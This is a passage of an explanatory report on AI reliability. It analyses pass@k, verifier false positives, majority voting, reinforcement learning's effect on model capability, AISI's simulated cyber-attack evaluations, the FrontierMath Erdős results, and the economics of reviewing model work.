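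|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.9% | 84% |
| 2 | 14.6% | 58% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 38% |

The tests accept programs for the easy tasks almost immediately, so later acceptances come mostly from hard tasks. With unlimited attempts, the tests would accept a program for every task, but only 72% of those programs would be correct.

How long to continue depends on how much harm a wrong answer does relative to the benefit of a correct one. If the two are equal, the second attempt in the table is worth making and the third is not. If the harm is more than about five times the benefit, even the first attempt does more harm than good on average. In experiments by Stroebl and colleagues, with the harm set at four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even with computing power counted as free. When the harm was set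 lower, the models differed a lot. Wrong acceptances rose steeply with further attempts for Llama 3.1 70B and only gradually for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not find out why.

Stroebl and colleagues used short problems, old models and tests written by people. They did not try tests written by a model, which a developer today would often use. A model that misunderstands a task might build the same misunderstanding into its tests, which would raise f for exactly the answers it tends to give.

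*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic marking with marking by hand. Models scored higher under automatic marking, and the gap persisted as the number of attempts grew. Wrong acceptances were more common on harder benchmarks and for general models than for models specialised in mathematics. Both findings fit the formula, since p is probably lower on harder benchmarks and for general models.

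With real software, the tests can also give different results on the same program. Brown and colleagues found such tests in 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite issues. Some programs passed only by luck, for example because they left the items of a set in an arbitrary order. Making 250 attempts increases the chance that at least one will pass this way. Their overall results were similar when they removed those issues.

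Developers also use verifiers to choose which answers to train a model on. Stroebl and colleagues point out that wrong answers the verifier accepts would then enter the training data. Researchers also disagree about whether such training does more than raise the success rate on the first attempt.

### Voting without a verifier

Without a verifier, the usual method is to ask the question many times and take the most common answer. If there are two possible answers and each vote is independently right with probability 0.6, a majority of 11 votes is right about 75% of the time, but this falls to about 25% if each vote is right with probability 0.4. Voting amplifies the model's existing tendency toward the right or wrong answer, and more votes amplify it further. With 101 votes, the two figures become 98% and 2%.

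When there are more than two possible answers, the correct one can win a vote without a majority, as long as it is more common than any single wrong answer. If a model is right 30% of the time, a large vote over its answers can reliably pick the correct one when the errors are spread widely, but will pick the wrong one when 35% of the answers are the same mistake.

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, call a question easy if the correct answer would win with infinitely many votes, and hard if a wrong answer would. More votes help on easy questions and hurt on hard ones, so average accuracy on a benchmark can rise and then fall as votes are added. The following figures are for a benchmark with two possible answers per question, where p = 0.9 for half of the questions and p = 0.4 for the other half.

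| Votes per question | Questions with p = 0.9 | Questions with p = 0.4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| 3 | 97% | 35% | 66% |
| 11 | almost 100% | 25% | 62% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 2% | 51% |

Three votes capture most of the possible gain on the easy questions. After that there is little left to win, while the losses on the hard questions continue. Chen and colleagues derive a formula for the best number of votes in such a mixture. If a share α of the questions is easy, with success probability p₁, and the rest are hard, with p₂, the best number is about

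2 · ln[ (α / (1 − α)) · (2p₁ − 1) / (1 − 2p₂) ] / ln[ p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)) ]

For the benchmark in the table, this is 2.8, which rounds to three. The same rise and fall occurred when GPT-3.5, now a very old model, voted on high-school physics questions. Asking the model before the vote to discard answers it judged wrong didn't reliably help. On the physics questions, accuracy with this filter fell at first and rose later.

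Even when voting does no harm, extra attempts soon stop improving its results. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer MATH problems repeatedly. As the number of attempts per problem rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried three ways of choosing an answer: a majority vote, a second model that scored each solution, and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly. The correct answers were often too rare among the attempts to win a vote.

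### A million steps without an error

Voting works best on small steps that the model nearly always gets right. The clearest demonstration uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In 2025, Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models that each wrote out the whole solution alone. The models did well up to five or six disks, and then their success rate dropped to zero.

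Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disk puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. For every move, they made a fresh call to the model, gave it the general strategy, the current disk positions and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. The software sampled answers to each step until one led every other by a fixed number of votes, then passed the new position to the next call.

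The mathematics of such a lead is simple when there are only two candidate answers. Suppose voting stops when one answer leads by m votes. Any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer ahead has a mirror image, with every vote reversed, that ends with the wrong answer ahead. The winner has m more votes than the loser in both, so the first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^m times as likely as the second. The odds of choosing correctly are therefore the model's own odds raised to the power m, and the accuracy of a step becomes

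1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^m)

| Lead required, for p = 0.99 | Accuracy per step | Success over a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single answer) | 99% | almost 0 |
| 2 | 99.99% | almost 0 |
| 3 | 99.9999% | 36% |
| 4 | 99.999999% | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead multiplies the odds that a step is correct by 99, which adds two nines to its accuracy. A lead of m votes takes about m/(2p − 1) calls per step on average, or 3.1 calls for a lead of three and 4.1 for a lead of four. Raising the success rate from 36% to 99% therefore takes only a third more computing power. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, and Meyerson and colleagues conclude that the total computation for s steps grows as s · ln(s).

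GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was on the order of one step in 1,000, and requiring a lead of three votes was enough for the run to finish without a wrong move, after at least 3.1 million calls. One success is weak evidence of how often the whole procedure would succeed, but the million separate votes provide much stronger evidence about the reliability of the individual steps.

The puzzle suits the method unusually well:

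- The strategy was known in advance, and the researchers put it in every prompt. A short computer program can follow the same strategy, as they acknowledge.
- The position of the disks contains everything needed for the next move, so no call had to carry a long history.
- Every step has one correct answer in a fixed format, so software can count identical votes.
- The steps are about equally hard, and for nearly all of them the correct move is much the likeliest answer.

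Dividing the work into single moves was essential. If one call had to produce many moves, few calls would get every move right, though those that did would still agree. By the researchers' cost formula, with p = 0.99 for each move, 100 moves per call would cost nearly three times as much as one move per call, and 1,000 would cost thousands of times as much.

Voting helped much less with the running totals in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, and it did not reproduce the gains from using a larger model. All the votes at a given turn started from the same record, including any mistakes in it. The Hanoi experiment probably reduced this problem by using fresh calls.

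Much ordinary work lacks the features in the list. Two programmers can fix the same bug with different code, and an agent planning a research project has no agreed list of steps. Meyerson and colleagues tried a more general version, in which models also vote on how to divide up the task. They describe early results on multiplying large numbers as promising, but leave open whether some important problems can't be divided this way.

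### Errors that attempts share

These calculations all assume that attempts at the same task are independent. Attempts that start fresh are usually independent in the sense that one doesn't influence the next. But they share the model, the wording and the task, so whatever makes the task hard for one attempt makes it hard for the others too.

The share of variance that lies between tasks measures this, because it equals the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts at a randomly chosen task. That share is two thirds for the three-group model based on GPT-5's results. If two such agents serve as backups for each other, both will fail on about 42% of tasks, compared with 25% if their failures were independent.

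How much voting helps also depends on whether the wrong answers agree. Voting can remove errors that vary between attempts, but if one wrong answer is the most common, a vote over enough attempts will almost certainly select it. Hägele and colleagues found that errors vary more when models reason for longer, which suggests that voting can help more in those cases, as long as the correct answer is still the most common one.

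The Hanoi experiment tested independence on a far larger scale. In a preliminary check, Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step went wrong both times. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because at an error rate near 1 in 1,000, each run would contain only about ten errors. The check could easily miss some tendency for the same steps to fail in both runs.

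If errors in the full run had been independent and equally likely at every step, the first two votes would both have been wrong on no more than one or two of the million steps. The actual number was much higher when the software accepted long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and formatting mistakes often came with confused reasoning. Discarding both kinds of answer barely changed the average error rate, but it removed many of the cases where both votes were wrong. A few steps remained unusually difficult for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

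A single bad step can make voting fail. Suppose the model is right 99.9% of the time on all but one of a million steps, and on that one it chooses a particular wrong move 60% of the time. A normal test could not distinguish its average accuracy from 99.9%. With a lead of three, voting gets the bad step right 23% of the time, so the whole task succeeds at most that often. Requiring a lead of ten lowers this to 2%. Rewording the question might help if the error depends on the exact prompt. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording and using several different models, but they tested neither.

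Different models do not fail independently either. All the models in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment had failed the same half of the problems, so a vote among their answers could not have produced a correct program for any of that half. These shared failures don't show how often the models made the same mistake, and some shared failures may not be the models' fault. Stroebl and colleagues found 28 MBPP problems on which every program that passed the original tests failed the longer list of tests, whichever model wrote it. They traced this mainly to a bug in the longer list's checking code.

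### The cost in computing power

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a question with two possible answers, and the user wants 99%. With a perfect verifier, six attempts are enough. A majority vote takes about 130 attempts, and stopping when one answer leads by 12 votes takes about 60 on average. A verifier can therefore save a lot of computation, but if the verifier is a person, the time spent checking can cost more than the attempts.

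Many cheap attempts can beat one expensive one. Brown and colleagues compared the prices of running three models on the 300 SWE-bench Lite issues, using the same agent software for each.

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

Those are 2024 prices. An issue counts as "solved" if at least one of the five attempts passed its tests, and a user with a new bug may not have such tests. At the same price per attempt, the 250 attempts that reached 56% would have cost about $540, ten times as much as Claude's single attempts.

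After that, the number of attempts needed rises steeply. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reanalysed the same attempts, leaving out the 34 issues with unreliable tests, and estimated a power-law exponent of 0.12. With that exponent, halving the share of unsolved issues takes about 320 times as many attempts, and cutting it tenfold, which adds one nine, takes about 200 million times as many. For a Llama 3.1 8B model on HumanEval, where the exponent was 0.34, one more nine takes nearly 900 times as many. These figures extend the fitted curve far beyond the data, and if the model can never solve some of the issues, even 200 million times as many won't be enough. On a single task with p = 0.5, by contrast, each nine takes only three or four more attempts.

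Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) argue in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that because pass@k can't exceed 100%, a developer whose budget for attempts grows slowly will eventually come close, in percentage points, to one whose budget grows much faster. The second developer's lead can still keep growing when measured in nines.

The order of the attempts can matter more than their number. On the SWE-bench Lite issues, *More Bang for the Buck* compared retrying each issue until the agent solves it with moving on after every failed attempt and returning later to the unsolved ones. Solving 15% of the issues took 9,576 attempts the first way and 293 the second, because an agent that retries each issue until it succeeds spends nearly all its attempts on the issues it is least likely to solve.

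## When a higher success rate counts as a new capability

People disagree about whether a model that solves a problem once in 250 attempts can solve it.

On the existence view, a model has a capability if it ever genuinely succeeds, and further training only makes the capability dependable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this as a working rule in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, treating a problem as within a model's potential scope if any of the model's sampled answers is correct. On the dependability view, a model lacks a capability until it succeeds often enough for someone to rely on it. On the budget view, the question has no answer until someone states how many attempts the model gets, what resources it may use on them, and how anyone would recognise a success.

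Taken literally, the existence view implies that every language model has nearly every capability. Because a model can draw any token in its vocabulary, it has some chance of producing any text, including the correct proof of a hard theorem. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) make this point in *The Invisible Leash* and count a question as accessible only if the chance of a verified success exceeds a stated threshold. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would form a correct solution given astronomically many attempts, but answer that their models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is practical. That answer depends on a limit on attempts, so in practice they hold the budget view with a large budget.

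The dependability view is hard to defend for tasks where one success is enough. Nobody needs a system that proves the same theorem 99 times in 100, because a single proof that passes a proof checker establishes the theorem. The view is much more plausible where nobody can check the work or where failures do harm. An agent that issues the right refund one time in ten can't handle refunds in any sense useful to a shop. Since the required success rate depends on the job, on this view a model could gain or lose a capability just by moving from one job to another.

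The budget view avoids both problems, but it does not produce a single ranking of models. One model may do better with one attempt and another with 256, as has happened in experiments on how training changes models.

### Sudden abilities and smooth gains

An older dispute was about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

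In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps were a mirage created by the scoring. Fogelson and colleagues restate the argument with formulas. A model's loss, L, measures how badly it predicts the next token. After subtracting the part that no model could remove, the probability of the right token is about e^(−L). With tokens as the steps, the p^n formula gives the chance that all T tokens of an answer are right:

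e^(−LT)

The loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power for training. The score for whole answers stays near zero over a wide range and then climbs quickly, at least on the usual graph, where each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the computing power. The table shows this for a 50-token answer, where the loss halves with each row.

| Loss per token | Each token right | Whole answer right | At least one right answer in 100 attempts |
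|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82% | 0.005% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.7% | 49% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 8% | almost 100% |
| 0.025 | 98% | 29% | almost 100% |
| 0.0125 | 99% | 54% | almost 100% |

Progress looks steady when tokens are scored, but scoring whole answers makes an ability seem to jump into view near the bottom of the table. If the model is allowed 100 attempts, the jump comes earlier, with the score reaching about half in the second row instead of the fifth. Each halving of the loss takes about 90 times as much training compute under the scaling law that Fogelson and colleagues use, so the number of attempts greatly affects when an ability seems to emerge.

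One reply is that the jump in fully correct answers still matters to users, since a program with only 95% of its tokens right probably won't run. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use the same coding agent. One reviews the agent's code regularly and wants fewer errors between reviews, but notices less and less difference between models as they improve. The other wants the agent to complete longer tasks, and keeps benefiting from better models.

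Another reply comes from *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this research, which concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not all of them. In some experiments, researchers trained the same model several times from different random starting points, and the results fell into two clusters, one of runs that had the skill and one of runs that didn't. The average over many such runs can rise gradually even though each run jumps, just as a 50% benchmark score can come from a model that always solves half of the tasks.

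Schaeffer's argument explains how a jump can occur without a sudden change in the model, but it can't show that a particular jump arose this way. To find out, researchers have to look at finer-grained scores and repeated training runs.

### Better on the first attempt, worse on the 256th

The same question arises about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use to improve models at mathematics and programming. The model writes a group of answers to each training problem, a program marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. In a common version called GRPO, answer i affects the training in proportion to

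(rᵢ − r̄) / s

where rᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of these marks in the group.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this training, giving each many attempts per problem. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 821 competition problems they had kept out of training.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
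|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the success rate on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts the untrained model solved about 43 more problems than the fully trained one. On Minerva, another mathematics benchmark, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version with 128 attempts. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, the untrained 7B model solved 23 at least once, and the trained one solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made existing solutions easier to find but taught the models no new ones.

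Their figures are better evidence of a loss from long training than of a universal rule. Three of the six training algorithms they compared on the same 821 problems scored less than a point above the untrained model at 256 attempts.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, explains how training can make a model lose solutions. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight answers contains no correct one 92% of the time. All eight answers then get the same reward, so under the GRPO formula they have no effect on training. Training on other problems changes the same parameters and may make the rare solution even rarer before it is rewarded. The untrained model had a 92% chance of solving this problem at least once in 256 attempts, so losing the solution lowers the score at 256 attempts even as the single-attempt score rises.

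Zhou tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. After ordinary training, the model no longer solved some problems that it had solved only rarely before. A modified training method kept the model close to its original behaviour on any problem it had failed in all eight trial attempts. The model trained this way kept more of the rare solutions and scored higher than the ordinarily trained model, both with one attempt and with many.

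Reinforcement learning doesn't have to cause these losses. In Zhou's idealised case, where training uses the exact average reward instead of estimating it from small samples, reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of success on every problem by the same factor and can't lower any of them.

### Lucky answers

Allowing many attempts also rewards guessing when answers are short. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer to a given problem, and 8,192 guesses would almost always include it. A high score on AIME with thousands of attempts is not evidence of mathematical reasoning unless someone checks the working.

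Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. They removed the AIME problems that the untrained model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, which left 18, and read the successful solutions to the hardest of those. The untrained model had at least one valid solution for five of six problems, excluding a seventh whose solution was hard to judge because it skipped steps. The trained model had at least one for four of six. They found the same crossover in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

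Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, used another language model to check the reasoning on a larger scale. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. On this measure, DAPO-Qwen-32B, a trained model, beat the untrained Qwen2.5-32B at every number of attempts up to 1,024. They also proved that rewarding only final answers makes correct reasoning more likely on average, as long as correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than faulty reasoning does. The proof assumes large groups that contain both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't cover the rarely solved problems in Zhou's explanation.

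The judge required reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, which penalizes an untrained model that reaches a valid solution but skips steps. The result still undermines the claim that untrained models reason more widely on short-answer mathematics. The evidence from programming is mixed. Wen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by a different Chen and colleagues, where a trained model kept its lead on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of recent programming problems.

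### Longer training and outside help

Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that earlier experiments had trained models too briefly and mostly on mathematics, which the models already knew well beforehand. Their method, ProRL, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer and on more kinds of problems. They reported new patterns of reasoning but acknowledged that the model did worse on some tasks when allowed many attempts.

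Wu and colleagues, including Liu, later gave a ProRL model and its starting model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the benchmark.

| Result with many attempts | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both models solved it | 2,388 |
| Only the ProRL model solved it | 48 |
| Only the starting model solved it | 175 |
| Neither solved it | 793 |

Some of these gains and losses are luck, because a model with a one in 5,000 chance of success on each attempt may or may not succeed within 4,096 attempts. Luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so the net loss is real. But the starting model had solved three quarters of the questions, so there were far more questions to lose than to gain. The ProRL model lost about 7% of the questions the starting model had solved and gained about 6% of those it hadn't.

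The results differed by task. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, an earlier ProRL model succeeded on 96% of single attempts and the starting model on 12%, but both solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On a task that involved counting animals' legs, the trained model succeeded on 28% of single attempts and the starting model on 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model solved 30% of questions and the starting model 40%. On three other tasks, including colouring graphs with 20 vertices, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested.

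Pass@k can show that a problem has become solvable within a given number of attempts, but even a lead at the largest budget doesn't show whether the model learned a new method or became more likely to use an old one. Suppose training multiplies the odds of success on every problem by 200. A success probability of 10% becomes 96%, which looks like better reliability. A success probability of one in 100,000 becomes about one in 500, which raises the chance of solving the problem within 1,024 attempts from 1% to 87% and looks like a new capability.

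Researchers also disagree about when in training the gains occur. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training narrows the range of problems a model can solve (its coverage) and prolonged training widens it. Wu and colleagues saw the reverse on two mathematics benchmarks, where coverage rose partway through training but ended lower than it started.

More training steps alone may stop helping. In *BroRL* (2025), continuing ProRL for about 134 hours left the model's mathematics score almost unchanged and lowered its puzzle score from 62.1 to 61.5. Sampling more answers per problem beat both scores within about 98 hours and eventually raised the mathematics score to 63.0 and the puzzle score to 63.1. This fits Zhou's explanation, since larger groups of answers are more likely to contain a rare success. But these scores don't distinguish newly solvable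 problems from ones the model had come to solve more often.

The clearest gains at large k came from training that included a teacher's solutions. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first identified the problems that each model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on the teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these problems, then used ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five small models and three mathematics benchmarks, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points. Reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. Two of the three benchmarks were AIME exams, so some of these successes may have been guesses. The gain also doesn't show what reinforcement learning can achieve alone, because the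 teacher supplied solutions that the model hadn't found.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a consensus that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the starting model. Training makes a model more consistent on problems it can already solve, and may produce new behaviour on problems just at the edge of its ability. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but most of it comes from open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Leading developers train much larger models, and nobody outside those companies has made the same before-and-after comparison on them.

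### A first success and a higher success rate

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a test called The Last Ones, in which an agent must complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI estimates this would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

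The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts with each version are too few to show that the rise from three successes to six reflects any difference in reliability. The 95% confidence interval for the success probability is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten, and 26% to 88% for six. If both versions were equally reliable, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 0.37 by Fisher's exact test. To have a good chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%, AISI would need about 40 attempts with each version.

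The first completion needs no such comparison, because one verified success proves that the model can finish within the budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. It doesn't prove that earlier models couldn't, since a model with a 20% chance of finishing each attempt would fail all ten about one time in nine. The same test gives a p-value of 0.21 for the difference between Opus 4.6's 0 in 10 and Mythos Preview's 3 in 10.

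The number of steps completed gives some idea of how close Opus 4.6 was. If a model were equally likely to get stuck at every step, an average of 16 steps would imply finishing about 22% of the time, and an average of 22 steps about 46%. Both models finished less often than that. The later steps may be harder than the earlier ones, or the difference may be due to chance, since the samples are small.

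The later version of Mythos Preview also finished AISI's second simulated network, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concludes that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of what it can do. These new completions are better evidence for that than the rise from 3 to 6, though they also can't show that the earlier version had no chance of finishing.

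These results depend on the token budget. Mythos Preview was still completing more steps as it approached 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that a larger budget would help further. In a separate set of shorter tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest, and it did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, and agents weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI says it can't tell from these tests whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

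### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematical proof is the best case for the existence view, because one correct proof is enough and software can check it. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested models on 68 conjectures posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for formal proofs, so it couldn't score by guessing. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

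GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and four other models resolved none. Epoch AI, the research organisation where Adamczewski works, then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different agent settings. Astra resolved five over all its attempts.

| Conjecture | Attempts that resolved it | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
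| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

On the existence view, Astra could resolve five of these conjectures, while on the dependability view it could resolve perhaps two. On the budget view, it could resolve two with one attempt at $300. Epoch AI didn't yet know Astra's prices and underestimated its spending, so attempts in the official run could cost more than $500. In that run, Astra disproved conjecture 1, which dates from 1931, for $405. Adamczewski and Bloom did not count this result, but with a limit of $405 the score would have been three.

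Astra's repeated attempts are better evidence of its reliability than its score is. On a first inspection, its six disproofs of conjecture 74 used three distinct arguments, so the model was not just finding the same lucky route each time. Six successes in six attempts are still compatible with a success probability as low as about 61%, by the same 5% standard as the rule of three. The other four models had only one attempt each at conjectures 74 and 126, and all eight attempts failed, while Astra succeeded in ten out of ten. This is strong evidence that Astra was better than the group, but two failures per model are too few to tell us much about any one of them.

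The failures on any one of the remaining conjectures are also weak evidence of how likely the model is to solve it. Epoch AI made 172 attempts at 56 of these conjectures without a success, which suggests an average success probability below about 2% per attempt. But each conjecture had only two to five attempts, and a model with a 50% chance of solving a conjecture on each attempt would fail three times in a row one time in eight.

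The extra successes were expensive. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all attempts at more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Without such figures, a reader can't tell a model that usually solves a problem from one that solved it once in a thousand attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce successes but not failures, and call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator".

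By October 29, 2026, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The 17 came from different solvers with different budgets, and Epoch AI includes solutions whether or not AI was involved, so 25% is not any model's success rate.

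## What a higher success rate is worth

The value of a higher success rate depends on the consequences of a failure and on whether anyone checks the work. A user who checks every result pays for the checking however good the model is, but loses only the time it takes to redo the task when the model fails. Skipping the check saves that money but risks a failure doing damage before anyone notices.

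### The cost of delegating a task

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p. If a person reviews the result and redoes the task by hand after a failure, the expected cost is

model + review + (1 − p) × redo

If nobody reviews the result, the expected cost is

model + (1 − p) × loss

where the loss is the damage from a failure that nobody notices in time.

The table shows both costs when an attempt by the model costs 1, a review costs 20, doing the task by hand costs 100 and an unnoticed failure costs 2,100.

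| Success probability | Cost with review | Cost without review | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71 | 1,051 | 71 |
| 90% | 31 | 211 | 31 |
| 99% | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 21.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Review is worth its cost as long as the error rate is above

review / (loss − redo)

In this example that is 20/2,000, or 1%, so review becomes unnecessary at 99% success. Going from 90% to 99% saves 9. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds only a tenth as many percentage points but saves 18.9, because the user can drop the review.

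Going from 50% to 90% still saves the most, at 40, but that is only 1 per percentage point, because a failure costs 100 to redo while the user is reviewing the work. Above 99%, a failure costs 2,100, so each point saves 21.

Delegating a task to a model and reviewing the result costs more than doing the task by hand until the model's success probability reaches 21%. An improvement from 1% to 20% is therefore worth nothing to someone who gives the model one attempt.

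These figures assume that the reviewer catches every failure. If the reviewer missed a tenth of them, delegating to a model with a 50% success rate would cost 171 instead of 71, and the model would need a success rate of about 74%, rather than 21%, for delegating to cost less than doing the work by hand.

### Larger and smaller losses

An improvement is usually most valuable when it makes the model reliable enough that reviewing its work is no longer worthwhile. The success rate needed for this is higher when a failure would cause a larger loss.

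| Loss from an unnoticed failure | Review stops being worth it at | Saved by going from 90% to 99% | From 99% to 99.9% | From 99.9% to 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 90% | 27 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 2,100 | 99% | 9 | 18.9 | 1.9 |
| 20,100 | 99.9% | 9 | 0.9 | 18.1 |

With the other costs unchanged, raising the success rate from 99% to 99.9% is worth more than raising it from 90% to 99% only if the loss from an unnoticed failure is between about 1,600 and 12,000. If the loss is smaller, the user can stop reviewing at a lower success rate and has little left to save once the rate reaches 99%. If the loss is larger, unnoticed failures are still so expensive at 99.9% that dropping the review saves little or nothing.

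Kwa wrote in his January 2026 note for METR that tasks where reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify can need a success probability of 98% or more to be worth automating. He gave no calculation, but we can use the formulas to estimate the loss at which that threshold would apply. If checking takes as long as doing the work, the only real choice is between doing it by hand and trusting the model unchecked. With the costs above, a threshold of 98% would then correspond to a loss of about 5,000, or 50 times the cost of the work.

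As models improve, each failure may take more work to fix or do more harm. Kwa expects that a model that needs half as many human interventions will fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work. If failures become half as common but take twice as long to fix, the user spends as much time on rework as before. Misbehaviour, an example from Fogelson and colleagues, can do more harm as models become more capable. If the error rate halved every year while the harm from each failure tripled, the expected harm would still rise by 50% a year.

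A user also needs evidence before they stop reviewing the model's work. Since nobody has measured 99% horizons, the user has to rely on the model's record on that job. By the rule of three, showing a 99% success rate takes about 300 attempts without a failure. A company that does a task 50 times a year would need six years to make that many attempts, and developers would have replaced the model several times by then.

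### OpenAI's estimates for professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used a formula of the same kind to estimate how much models could save on office work. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and were written by professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. A task may call for a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a design file. On the 220 tasks analysed, a professional took an average of 404 minutes ($361) to do the work and 109 minutes ($86) to review a model's version.

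Their formula for the expected cost is

model + review + (1 − w) × human

where w is the model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which an expert preferred the model's work to a professional's. The experts did not know which was which, although the style sometimes gave the model away.

The table gives the cost of a professional working alone divided by the cost with the model's help, as estimated in October 2025. A figure below 1 means the model made the work more expensive.

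| Model | Win rate | One attempt, then a person redoes it | Repeated attempts until one is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-5's attempts cost less than a dollar each, so nearly all of the expense was human time. With these averages, the model starts to save money at a win rate of about 24%. Even a model that won every comparison would make the work only about four times cheaper, because the $86 review would remain. The professional's price is 474 times GPT-5's, but that ratio ignores quality and review.

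The estimates for repeated attempts assume that the model has the same chance of winning on every task. If it loses some tasks every time, as model A does, the savings would be smaller, because each further attempt at those tasks wastes another review. Patwardhan and colleagues mention that the user can improve the instructions after a bad attempt and that reviews get faster with practice, both of which would increase the savings.

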